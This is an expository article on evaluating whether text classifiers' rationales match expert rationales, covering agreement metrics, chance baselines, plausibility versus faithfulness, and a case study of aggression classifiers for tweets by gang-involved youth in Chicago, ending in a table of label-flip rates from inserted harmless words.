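# Measuring whether a classifier's reasons match those of human experts

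## What is compared and how agreement is scored

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as offensive or harmless for a comment, or healthy or diseased for a chest X-ray. Developers mostly judge it by accuracy, the share of labels it gets right. Accuracy doesn't show which parts of the input led to the label, and a classifier can be accurate by relying on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer in its training data. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies how such systems arrive at their outputs, therefore also compare the features behind a model's decisions with those that experts in the subject would cite. A rationale is the part of an input, such as a few words or a region of an image, that serves as the reason for a label. An expert rationale is one that a lawyer, radiologist or other specialist has marked or named.

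*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical classifiers that both correctly label a film review as positive. One relies on the words "great movie", which any reader would cite, and the other on words unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film.

Real classifiers can differ in a similar way. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on HateBRXplain, which contains about 7,000 Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians. Two experts had judged whether each comment was offensive and highlighted the words that supported their judgment. Two of the classifiers reached the same accuracy, 90.4%. One had been trained to focus its attention on the words the experts highlighted, and the other on words picked at random.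 Token F1, which measures agreement with the experts' highlights on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.745 for the expert-guided classifier and 0.535 for the randomly guided one.

An agreement score depends on what the experts record, how researchers extract the model's reasons, and how they compare the two. Each choice can change the score substantially, even if the model stays the same.

### What the experts record

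In text, experts usually highlight words or sentences. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets with human rationales. Annotators marked short spans in the film reviews, while most of the other datasets record whole sentences. A radiologist may outline a region of an image, and a dermatologist may choose from a list of named features. People can also explain a label in their own words. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, call these explanations free-form rationales. They are harder to compare with a model's rationales because they have no fixed place in the input.

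The instructions given to annotators also affect what they highlight. In e-SNLI, one of the ERASER datasets, some highlights reflect the rules rather than the annotators' judgment. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators had to highlight at least one word in each sentence when the two contradicted each other. They could highlight words only in the second sentence when the first neither implied nor contradicted it.

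It matters more whether annotators mark all the evidence or only enough to justify the label. Someone who finds one clearly negative sentence in a long film review can justify the label "negative" and stop. DeYoung and colleagues call such a rationale sufficient but not comprehensive, and for several datasets they paid for a second round in which annotators marked all the evidence.

When several people mark the same text, researchers must also decide how to merge their marks. The usual rule is majority vote, which drops a word that only one expert thought decisive. Including every word that anyone marked preserves that word, along with any stray highlights. Muscato and colleagues also tried graded weights, so that a word marked by one of three annotators counts for less than a word marked by all three.

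### How to obtain the model's reasons

A neural network outputs a label and a probability, but no reasons. An attribution method scores how much each input feature influenced the prediction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) sorts the methods for text into families, four of which matter most here.

The simplest method scores each word by deleting it and running the classifier again. In "a sometimes tedious film", the score for "tedious" is how much the probability of "negative" falls when the word is removed. This takes one run per word. The method can underrate words when a text makes the same point twice. If "dull" and "tedious" both occur, deleting either may change the probability little, because the other still supports the label. The shortened sentence may also be unlike anything in the training data, so some variants replace the word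 with likely alternatives instead of deleting it.

Gradient methods use calculus instead of deletion. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the label's score would change if those numbers shifted slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives a value for every word. For an image, it gives a value for every pixel, which researchers display as a heat map, or saliency map. A plain gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, accumulates gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

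A researcher can read attention weights directly from the model. Transformers, the networks behind most current language software, represent each word as a weighted mixture of all the words in the text, and the attention weights are the weights in that mixture. Muscato and colleagues took them from a summary position at the start of the text, or averaged them over all positions. DeYoung and colleagues point out that the network blends information from many words before it applies the weights, so a large weight on one position need not mean that the word there had a large influence.

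LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed, records the classifier's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum over words, to those predictions. The weights of this local surrogate are the word scores. The surrogate may match the classifier only roughly. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, note that the scores need not add up to the classifier's actual output, and that an absent word can still receive a score. SHAP, a related method, averages each word's contribution over combinations of the other words. It has a firmer mathematical basis, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

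### Overlap and ranking scores

An attribution method produces a ranking, whereas an expert usually gives a yes or no for each word. To compare the two as sets, researchers cut the ranking off at some point and treat the words above the cut as the model's rationale. Call that set M and the expert's set E. Precision is the share of M that the expert also marked, and recall is the share of E that M contains. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by everything that either set covers:

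F1 = 2 · |M ∩ E| / (|M| + |E|)

IoU = |M ∩ E| / |M ∪ E|

If an expert marks three words in a ten-word text, and these rank 1st, 3rd and 6th in the model's order of influence, the model's top three words include two of the expert's three. Precision and recall are then both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67. The two sets share two of the four different words they contain, so the IoU is 0.5.

For a single text, either score can be calculated from the other, since IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). Over a whole dataset, researchers use the two differently. DeYoung and colleagues, for instance, count a model's span as a match if its IoU with an expert's span exceeds 0.5, and then compute an F1 over the matches. Papers often report this figure as "IoU", although it is not an average overlap.

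The cut is somewhat arbitrary. In the example, taking the top five words instead of three lowers F1 to 0.5, and taking six returns it to 0.67. One can set the cut at the number of words the expert marked, as in the example, or at the average length of a human rationale in the dataset. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some of their attention layers removed, reports results for cuts at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the features.

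Average precision avoids the cut. Go down the model's ranking, and at each word that the expert marked, note the precision so far:

AP = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72

This is a standard way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve, and many papers report it under that name or as AUPRC. The score is highest when all the words the expert marked rank above all the others. A simpler ranking measure, the rationale rank, counts the words ranked above the most influential expert-marked word. Here it is 0, the best possible value.

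The same scores can be used for images, with pixels in place of words. Some studies use the share of the heat map's total value that falls inside the expert's outline, which also requires no cutoff.

All of these scores compare the positions of words and ignore their meaning. If an expert marks "terrible" and the model relies on "awful" two lines further down, the overlap is zero, though few people would say the two disagree about the review. Schlegel and colleagues raise the opposite risk, that two rationales can score high because most of their words match, even when their meanings differ.

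### Chance and human baselines

An F1 of 0.67 means little without some idea of what a worthless method would score. Three words drawn at random from the ten would contain, on average, 0.9 of the expert's three, so the expected F1 is 0.3. The other scores have their own chance levels:

| Score | Worked example | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1, top three words | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| IoU, top three words | 0.50 | 0.20 |
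| Average precision | 0.72 | 0.45 |

In a short text, a random ranking can have a high average precision because a marked word often lands near the top by luck. CoS-E, one of the ERASER datasets, consists of common-sense questions about 28 words long. DeYoung and colleagues gave the words random scores and obtained an AUPRC of 0.594. On the same questions, LIME reached 0.544 and gradients 0.585, both below chance, while attention reached 0.606, barely above it. Another dataset, Evidence Inference, consists of articles on clinical trials that average 4,761 words and punctuation marks, and random scores gave an AUPRC of 0.014. An AUPRC of 0.5 would therefore be below chance on CoS-E but more than thirty times the chance level on Evidence Inference.

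The other end of the scale is the agreement between human experts. Experts do not all mark the same words, so it makes little sense to fault a model for differing from one expert only as much as another expert would. Muscato and colleagues measured the overlap between annotators as an IoU of 0.67 for the Brazilian comments and 0.35 for HateXplain, a set of English posts with three annotators each. A model with an average IoU of 0.35 would match an annotator as well as another annotator does on the English posts, but much less well on the Brazilian comments.

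A classifier's score can be fairly compared with the experts' only if both use the same formula. On the Brazilian comments, the classifier with expert guidance has an "IoU" of 0.716, which counts matches above a threshold, while the experts' 0.67 measures plain overlap. The classifier's higher figure therefore doesn't show that it did better than the experts.

The human baseline also depends on how a study obtains it. On BoolQ, which pairs yes-or-no questions with Wikipedia articles, DeYoung and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.62 between individual annotators and the majority of their group. This figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's marks helped form the majority. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 for film sentiment and 0.64 for judgments of grammar, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Its two annotators were checking rationales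 proposed by a language model, and people who start from the same suggestion tend to agree more than people who start from unmarked text. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, four annotators shared only three examples per dataset, too few for a reliable baseline.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

All the scores above measure plausibility, which is how well a model's rationale matches what people consider a good reason. Faithfulness is how well a rationale reflects what the prediction depended on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers must define and test the two separately, because a rationale can have either property without the other.

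Their example is a system with an extra component, trained on explanations by people, that writes an explanation for each decision. The component will produce text that sounds right, but nothing ties the text to how the system reached its decision. Suppose a judge receives such an explanation with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes the explanation for a true account of the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it has legal consequences.

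Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of measuring faithfulness by how much an explanation helps its users. A heat map could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the maps that highlight punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the maps showed nothing about how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true to the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

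Later papers make similar distinctions. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of neural networks that operate on graphs, objects to the older term "explanation accuracy" for agreement with human rationales, because the match may reflect the humans' reasoning rather than the model's. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) extends the point to large language models, arguing that a convincing written rationale shows that a model can generate rationales but doesn't establish what drove its decision.

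The usual reply is that agreement addresses the separate question of whether a model decides on grounds that people in the field would accept. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, themselves list uses for highlighted words that depend on a comparison with human expectations. A person affected by a decision can object that the model ignored a relevant passage. A developer can see whether an error came from relying on the wrong passage or from misreading the right one. A user who expects highlights on content words but finds them on commas has some reason to trust the prediction less.

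Resck and colleagues also answer a stronger form of the objection, which they attribute to Jacovi and Goldberg, that pursuing plausibility is an ethical problem because the explanation method would then aim to convince people. They respond that they never adjust the explanation method. They train the classifier partly on the human rationales without the surrounding text, so that it relies more on the marked words, and then apply unmodified LIME. With one small transformer on English hate speech, AUPRC rose by 1.1 percentage points and accuracy fell by 0.8. The gain is modest, but changing the model is importantly different from changing the explanation, even when both produce the same score.

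Agreement can also be evidence about the model, within limits. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) strongly criticize scoring attributions against human marks, but they acknowledge that methods such as deletion and gradients use no human annotations. If the output of these methods resembles an expert's highlights far more than expected by chance, the resemblance presumably comes from the model. *VisFIS* (2022), a study of visual question answering, states that a match with human explanations is evidence of human-like reasoning only to the extent that the model's explanation is faithful.

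That inference no longer holds once someone trains a model to produce explanations that agree with the experts'. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They added shortcuts to the pictures, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually appeared with one type of garment. In some runs they rewarded the network for saliency maps that concentrated on the garment, which mostly improved the maps. The share of the map on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on test images with randomly assigned shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. In other runs they added training images with everything except the garment masked out. Accuracy then rose by up to 4.8 points and the network relied more on the garment, while the saliency maps improved less.

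The same doubt applies to the Brazilian classifiers, because training had pushed their attention weights towards chosen words and the researchers then scored those same weights. There is some evidence that the classifiers differ in more than their attention weights. Deleting the words with the most attention lowered confidence by 0.45 in the classifier with expert guidance and by 0.27 in the other.

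### Three causes of low agreement

A low score sometimes means that the model's reasons differ from the expert's. Ju and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension model on RACE, a set of passages with multiple-choice questions, and it answered 65.7% of them correctly. When they blanked out the questions, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of all cases and in 68.4% of the cases it had originally answered correctly. A person would nearly always need the question and would mark it as part of the reason. An attribution method that accurately described this model's reasoning would often give the question little weight, so it would score badly against human rationales.

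The model may also rely on the words the expert marked while the attribution method fails to show it. DeYoung and colleagues applied several methods to the same BoolQ model. Its agreement with the human rationales was an AUPRC of 0.525 using attention, but only 0.072 using gradients and 0.073 using LIME, about the same as the 0.074 for random scores. The model and its predictions were identical throughout, so whether a study found agreement would have depended on the method it used. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compares the methods' word rankings directly, using a correlation in which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Attention and a gradient method correlated at about 0.45, while LIME's correlations with the others were near zero or negative.

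The usual independent test of which attribution method is truthful alters the words that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves, but the result depends on how the words are altered. Ju and colleagues could make any one of three attribution methods come out best by switching between deleting words, replacing them and blanking them out.

The expert's record may also be incomplete. In the ten-word example, the model's second most influential word counted as an error because the expert had not marked it. Suppose the expert thought it was a good reason but had already marked enough words to justify the label. Adding it to the record makes the model's top three words all hits and raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.86 and average precision from 0.72 to 0.92, although the model has not changed. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) examined six datasets and found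 that human rationales are often incomplete as a basis for a model's prediction. The marked words alone are not always enough for a model to reach the label, and the unmarked words can still support it. For images, Dembinsky and colleagues caution that outlines can be noisy or too coarse, and that even an accurate outline may not match the evidence a network uses.

The score is the same in all three situations, so telling them apart requires other evidence. A second attribution method can reveal errors in the first, though two methods of the same family may share their faults. A second expert can fill gaps in the record, as can the first expert by rechecking the words the model ranked highly. The most direct check on the model itself is to change the input and see whether the label changes, as Ju and colleagues did when they blanked out the questions, which requires no attribution method.

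## Tweets by gang-involved youth: ranking the words that experts marked

The rationale rank comes from a Columbia University project on tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) devised the measure in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* after finding that the project's best classifier often labelled tweets as aggressive because of words such as "a" and "on".

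The project aims to help outreach workers, who read social media by hand to find posts that may lead to violence and try to calm the people involved. There is some evidence that posts give advance warning. *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (Patton, Rambow and colleagues, 2018) studied 2,256 tweets by 235 users. After a tweet about a loss, such as a friend's death or imprisonment, aggressive tweets rose by 13% the next day and by 21% the day after, with no clear effect from the third day on. These figures describe only what people post, and *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals*, a later study of online grief in Chicago gang territories, notes that no research had yet determined how aggressive posts relate to offline violence.

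Zhong and colleagues concentrate on the "aggression" label because applying it wrongly could help to criminalise young Black and Latino people, who in their view are already criminalised too much. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* that the project shares its data and methods with violence-prevention organisations and not with the police, partly because of this risk. An outreach worker who acts on a false alarm may still waste time or offend someone, but is less likely than a police officer to get that person arrested.

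### The tweets and the earlier classifier

Zhong and colleagues examined tweets and a classifier from *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018). The dataset contains 4,936 tweets from a young gang member who died in 2014, the people she communicated with most, and other users like them. Social work researchers labelled the tweets, and young people from the area explained the slang. The researchers put 329 tweets (6.7%) in the aggression class, which covers insults, threats, bragging and challenges to authority. Another 734 expressed loss, and the remaining 3,873 were about other things. Two annotators read each of 3,000 tweets, and their Cohen's kappa for aggression was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

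The classifier is a convolutional network that scans a tweet for informative words and pairs of neighbouring words. Chang and colleagues first trained its word representations on about a million unlabelled tweets from the same community, because the language differs so much from standard English. They also gave the network context from the author's recent tweets and from the author's past exchanges with anyone the tweet mentions.

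The network was the most accurate system for the task at the time, but it found only 46.4% of the aggressive tweets, and just 38.3% of the tweets it labelled aggressive had that label in the data.

### How "a" and "on" came to light

Zhong and colleagues reproduced the network and measured each word's influence on its confidence in "aggression". They used the deletion method described earlier, but masked each word with a marker for an unknown word instead of removing it:

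influence of word i = confidence on the full tweet − confidence with word i masked

Zhong and colleagues then looked at the two most influential words in each of the 419 tweets that the network labelled aggressive. Many were expected, such as "dead" and curse words. But "on" ranked first in 24 tweets and "a" in 15, and both ranked second in others. "Into" and "of" also appeared. They conclude that the network relied heavily on such words, which give no sign of aggression, in more than 10% of its aggression predictions.

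With only 329 aggressive examples, a common word can easily appear somewhat more often in them than in the other tweets. Zhong and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which learns one weight per word, to the tweets. It picked up the same pattern, giving "on" a slightly larger weight towards aggression than "hate".

A flaw in the masking method might also have caused this result. Earlier research had found that removing the least influential word from a text could completely change which words ranked as most influential. If that happened here, the high rank of "on" would be weak evidence about the network. Zhong and colleagues therefore removed the least influential word from each of the 419 tweets and measured influence again. The top word stayed first in 379 tweets, fell to second in 33, and fell further in the other seven.

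This check makes it unlikely that the rankings were arbitrary, but the method still has a known difficulty with repetition. If a tweet contains two similar insults, the method could rank a minor word above both. Zhong and colleagues also inserted "a" and "on" into other tweets and found that this changed the labels of some, so the problem lay at least partly in the classifier.

They suspected that the network had learned other accidental patterns that nobody had noticed, so removing the two words from every tweet might not have been enough. To look for these patterns, they needed a record of which words should matter.

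### What the experts marked

Zhong and colleagues asked domain experts to mark the words that made each of the 329 aggressive tweets aggressive, defined as words whose removal would change the expert's mind about the label. They told the experts to mark the minimum set of words and leave out those with little meaning, such as "on", "basically" and "lol".

This rules out "on" in advance. The rule is sensible, and few people would call "on" a sign of aggression, but it means the experts' marks are not independent evidence against the word. Because the experts mark only a minimum set, they can also leave out good reasons, as described earlier for film reviews.

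The experts marked words in 274 of the 329 tweets. In the other 55, the aggression came from the context. The experts also recorded whether they needed an outside source, such as earlier posts or a news report, to recognise the aggression, and whether the aggression depended on the relationship between the author and another user. They used separate labels for pictures and links.

This project uses "expert" broadly. Frey and colleagues describe two young men, both former gang members. The university hired them to interpret tweets and used their readings to train social work students. The men knew, for instance, that a clapping-hands emoji can refer to a shooting. Zhong and colleagues don't describe the people who marked the words or report how often different experts would mark the same ones, so the results below have no human baseline.

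### Computing the rationale rank

The calculation is easiest to follow on a made-up text. Suppose a shop uses a classifier to find complaints, and it labels this message as one with a confidence of 0.90: "my parcel came late and the box was crushed". An expert marks "late" and "crushed". Masking each word in turn gives the following results for the five most influential words:

| Masked word | Confidence in "complaint" | Influence | Rank | Marked by the expert |
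|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | no |
| crushed | 0.68 | 0.22 | 1 | yes |
| was | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2 | no |
| late | 0.84 | 0.06 | 3 | yes |
| parcel | 0.87 | 0.03 | 4 | no |

A word's rank is the number of words with more influence than it has, so the most influential word has rank 0. The rationale rank of the whole text is the lowest rank of any marked word:

rationale rank = min over marked words i of rank(i)

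Here "crushed" has rank 1 and "late" has rank 3, so the rationale rank is 1. It would still be 1 if "late" had ranked last. Zhong and colleagues chose the minimum because they thought it unrealistic to expect a model to use every word an expert marked.

For a set of tweets, they report the average rationale rank and the share of tweets with a rank of 0. The second figure is easier to interpret. It is the share of tweets in which an expert marked the word that most influenced the model.

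### The rank expected by chance

A model whose influences had nothing to do with the experts' marks would still sometimes put a marked word near the top. To find its expected rank, put the n words of a text in random order, with d of them marked. The marked words divide the order into d + 1 gaps, counting the stretch before the first marked word and the stretch after the last. Each of the n − d unmarked words is equally likely to fall into any of these gaps. The rationale rank is the number of unmarked words in the first gap, so on average it is

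(n − d) / (d + 1) = (n + 1) / (d + 1) − 1

The parcel message has nine words, two of them marked, so this gives 10/3 − 1, or about 2.3. The probability of a rank of 0 is the share of words that are marked, here 2/9 or 22%.

The chance level falls quickly as experts mark more words. In a 15-word text, it is 7 with one marked word, 3 with three and about 1.7 with five. An average rank of 1.5 would be excellent with one marked word but barely better than chance with five.

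The paper's results tables don't include a baseline for a random ranking, or the tweet lengths and numbers of marked words needed to calculate one. A random ranking would put a marked word first in half of the tweets only if the experts had marked about half of the words, which is unlikely because they were told to mark the minimum set. The models below all score at least 43%, so they probably did better than chance, but the tables don't show by how much.

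### Training a network on the marked words

Zhong and colleagues also used the experts' marks to train a new classifier. They started from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a tweet one word at a time and updates an internal summary after each word. The network then averages the summaries using attention weights that add up to 1, combines the average with the same context information the earlier network used, and predicts a label.

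They set a target for the attention weights, which divides all the attention equally among the marked words and gives the others none. In the parcel message, "late" and "crushed" would each have a target of 0.5. During training, the network pays a penalty for departing from the target, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If A(i) is the network's attention to word i and d is the number of marked words, the penalty is

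attention loss = sum over marked words of (1/d) · ln[ (1/d) / A(i) ]

and the quantity that training reduces is

total loss = classification loss + 4 · attention loss

Zhong and colleagues chose the factor of 4 by trying different values. If the network spread its attention evenly over the nine words of the parcel message, each word would receive 0.11, and the attention loss would be ln(0.5 / 0.11), about 1.5. Raising the attention on "late" and "crushed" to 0.34 each would lower the loss to about 0.39.

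That is as low as it can go for this message. The formula for the attention weights lets the network weight one word at most about 7.4 times as heavily as another. Even with perfect training, "late" and "crushed" could together receive at most 68% of the attention. The other words always keep some influence, so the training discourages reliance on "a" and "on" but doesn't make it impossible.

### Similar accuracy, different ranks

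Zhong and colleagues compared five classifiers on tweets kept out of the training data. Each result combines five training runs by majority vote. Macro F1 summarises accuracy by averaging the F1 scores for aggression, loss and other. These scores compare predicted labels with the labels in the data, unlike token F1, which compares words.

| Classifier | Average rationale rank | Share at rank 0 | Share at rank 1 | Macro F1 |
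|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on marked words | 0.86 | 69% | 14% | 69.8 |
| Earlier network | 1.42 | 54% | 17% | 69.4 |
| LSTM without marked words | 1.73 | 50% | 15% | 68.0 |
| Earlier network with word representations from general Twitter data | 1.82 | 43% | 25% | 67.1 |
| Support vector machine from 2016 | 1.70 | 60% | 13% | 63.5 |

The comparison between the two LSTMs is the most informative because they differ only in whether training used the experts' marks. Using the marks halved the average rank, from 1.73 to 0.86, and raised macro F1 by 1.8 points. The LSTM trained with the marks beat the earlier network by only 0.4 points in macro F1, so that score alone gives little reason to prefer it.

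F1 rose more noticeably for the aggression class, whose words the experts had marked, from 38.4 to 43.0 between the two LSTMs. However, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that adding rationales could help a classifier on texts from a new domain, but that the results were inconsistent across tasks and types of model.

The shares at ranks 0 and 1 also show that training on marked words lowered the average rank mainly by making large mismatches less common. The LSTM trained on marked words had a rank of 2 or more in 17% of the tweets, against 35% for the other LSTM. When the rank was 2 or more, it averaged about 4.2 for the first LSTM and 4.5 for the second.

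The 2016 support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, was the least accurate of the five, yet it ranked a marked word first (rank 0) more often than the earlier network did, 60% of the time against 54%. Its average rank was worse because, when a marked word did not come first, it ranked further down. The support vector machine therefore agreed better with the experts by the share at rank 0, but the earlier network agreed better by average rank.

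### How a model can score well for the wrong reasons

A single marked word near the top of the ranking is enough for a good score. Suppose "crushed" had the most influence in the parcel message, followed by "the", "my" and "was", with "late" at the bottom. The rationale rank would be 0, the same as for a classifier that relied on "crushed" and "late" alone. In tweets with several insults, a classifier that recognises one common curse word could score 0 and still depend heavily on the word "on". The average precision described earlier would penalise this because it counts every marked word.

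Ranks also don't show the size of a word's influence. A marked word can rank first whether masking it lowers the confidence by 0.40 or by only 0.02, as long as masking any other word lowers it less. In the second case, the label may depend mainly on the information about the author's history, which the rationale rank leaves out.

The choice of tweets is a more serious problem. Zhong and colleagues' poster for the study says they average the rank over true positives, meaning aggressive tweets that the model also labelled aggressive. The measure leaves out false alarms because they have no marked words to rank. A false alarm is the error that could harm a young person with no aggressive intent, and it accounted for about six in ten of the earlier network's warnings. The discovery about "a" and "on", which prompted the measure, did take false alarms into account, because Zhong and colleagues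 looked at all 419 tweets that the network had labelled aggressive.

It also means that each model is scored on a different set of tweets. For example, one classifier might find only the 50 tweets with the most blatant insults and always give those insults the most influence, so its average rank would be 0. A second might do the same on those tweets but also find 50 subtler ones, with an average rank of 2. Its overall average would be 1, so it would look worse, although it found twice as many aggressive tweets and did equally well on the shared ones. Nothing in the results suggests that the LSTM trained on marked words won this way, since it also had the highest F1 for aggression, but the tables can't rule out some effect of this kind. Scoring every model on the 274 tweets with marked words, whatever label it predicted, would have avoided the problem.

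The best model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of annotation used to test it. The test tweets were not in its training data, so it could not have memorised their marks, but it could have learned the experts' marking habits, such as a tendency to mark curse words rather than the phrases around them. Marks from an expert who had not annotated the training data would be a harder test.

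Zhong and colleagues did avoid one form of circularity by training the attention weights but calculating the ranks by masking words. Many studies train attention and then score it directly, which can give very different results. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several classifiers on HateXplain, the English posts mentioned earlier. Adding human rationales to a recurrent network's training raised its token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506 when the network's rationales were read from attention, but only from 0.386 to 0.407 with LIME, which is based on how predictions change when words are removed. For BERT, a widely used transformer, the LIME score fell slightly, from 0.468 to 0.452.

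Eilertsen and colleagues' method had similarly mixed results. It raised the F1 for matched spans to 0.539, from 0.222 for the best earlier classifier, but its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary BERT. Removing the words with the most attention lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 for ordinary BERT. Attention had shifted to the words people marked, but there was little sign that the predictions depended on those words any more than before.

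Given this, the halved rationale rank is fairly good evidence that the LSTM's predictions came to depend more on the marked words.

### Testing the use of context

Chang and colleagues had given their network a summary of past exchanges between a tweet's author and the users it mentions, and accuracy improved. The improvement alone doesn't show that the network used the summary as an expert would. It might, for example, have learned that certain people post aggressive tweets more often.

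Zhong and colleagues could test this because the network adds the information about context just before its final step. The context's contribution to the aggression score is therefore a single number, which they could read without masking anything. They compared this number between tweets in which the experts said the relationship between users had contributed to the aggression and tweets in which it had not. It was 1.61 higher on average in the first group, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

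The score is in log-odds, so 1.61 multiplies the odds of "aggression" by about five. This would raise a tweet's probability from 50% to 83%. The contribution was large enough to change labels, and it tended to be higher in tweets where the experts also saw the relationship as a reason.

This kind of comparison is useful for features that nobody can highlight in the text, but here the experts could answer the question for only 71 of the 329 tweets (36 yes and 35 no). For many of the others, Twitter's access rules prevented them from seeing the context. The result is also only a correlation, and it doesn't rule out that the network recognised particular pairs of users whose exchanges were usually hostile.

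### Labels that the experts came to dispute

While marking words, the experts decided that 39 of the 329 tweets labeled aggressive (12%) might not be aggressive. Zhong and colleagues recorded these tweets as controversial but kept the old labels in their experiments to compare their results with those of Chang and colleagues. A model can therefore gain accuracy by reproducing labels that the experts now doubt.

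In one of these tweets, the author cursed the police and the state and ended with a sad face. The experts first had to decide whether anger or grief was dominant. They settled on "loss", partly because they knew that someone close to the author had recently been arrested. They then read the curse words, which would otherwise have justified "aggression", as an expression of grief.

This happened despite a near-perfect kappa of 0.94. Two annotators with similar training can agree and later change their minds together, and people with a different background may disagree with them. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared two Chicago residents with two social work students on 1,851 tweets with images from the same project. The two residents' aggression labels correlated at 0.54, and the two students' at 0.23. The residents labelled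 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets as aggressive, while the students labelled 2.9% and 4.8%.

Patton and colleagues suggest that the two groups feared different mistakes. For the residents, a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, while the students may have been wary of reinforcing a stereotype. The residents also recognised things the students could not, such as whether a hand sign shows loyalty to a gang or insults it. A model whose reasons match one group's could easily fail to match the other's, so a rationale rank depends on who marked the words.

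### Meaning that no word carries

The experts told Zhong and colleagues that marking words had not captured how they judged a tweet. They first used the context to work out what the words meant, then decided whether the tweet was aggressive. For example, one post accused people of loudly demanding the release of friends in prison while never sending them any money. An expert could mark the mild insult in the post, but the aggression lay in the accusation of hypocrisy.

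Of the 181 tweets for which the experts could tell whether they had needed an outside source, they said they had needed one for 107. For most of these tweets, then, the marked words were only part of the reason for the label.

Frey and colleagues describe a post in which a user wrote that he had not killed someone's friend and did not know him. It seemed to refer to a real death until the project's experts recognised the lines as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. A classifier that labelled the post aggressive because of the word "kill" would be wrong, although the same word could be a good reason to label a real threat aggressive. If the classifier relied on "kill" in a real threat and an expert had marked the word, the rationale rank would be 0.

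## The same tweet classifiers with harmless words inserted: counting flipped predictions

The rationale rank relies on masking to estimate how much each word influenced a prediction. Zhong and colleagues also tested the same five classifiers in a way that needs no such estimate. They added a harmless word, such as "a" or "on", to a tweet and ran the classifier again. If the label changed from "not aggressive" to "aggressive", the added word caused the change, because nothing else in the tweet was different. The flip rate is the share of altered tweets whose label changed in this way.

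### Choosing the words and placing them

To find words that a classifier might wrongly link to aggression, Zhong and colleagues started with the about 300 words that their logistic regression had weighted towards aggression. They picked 18 by hand that would fit into many tweets and that the experts did not use to decide on a label. The main results cover six of these: "a", "on", "da", "into", "of" and "that". Zhong and colleagues put the other twelve, which include "basically", "we" and an emoji, in an appendix because they did not consider those results significant. The six main words are therefore not typical, and most harmless words would cause fewer flips.

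Inserting a word in the wrong place can turn a tweet into nonsense, so the researchers used a language model to find the best place. They trained it on about 800,000 unlabelled tweets from the same community to predict each word from the words around it, which lets it score how likely a tweet is. A text of n words has n + 1 places for a new one, so "I told you he was late" has seven places for "that". A good language model would score "I told you that he was late" above "I told that you he was late".

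Zhong and colleagues inserted each of the 18 words into every labelled tweet at the word's most likely position. They kept the 800 altered tweets whose language model scores fell least from the original. Every classifier labelled the same 800 pairs of original and altered tweets. The flip counts are averages over 25 trained copies of each classifier, so they are not whole numbers.

### How often the labels changed

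For "a", the earlier network flipped on 26.56 of the 800 tweets on average, or 3.3%, and the LSTM trained on marked words flipped on 13.52, or 1.7%. The table gives the rates for all six main words, in per cent:

| Inserted word | Support vector machine from 2016 | Earlier network | Earlier network with general Twitter data | LSTM without marked words | LSTM trained on marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
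| a | 5.5 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| on | 15.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| da | 4.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| into | 14.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| of | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
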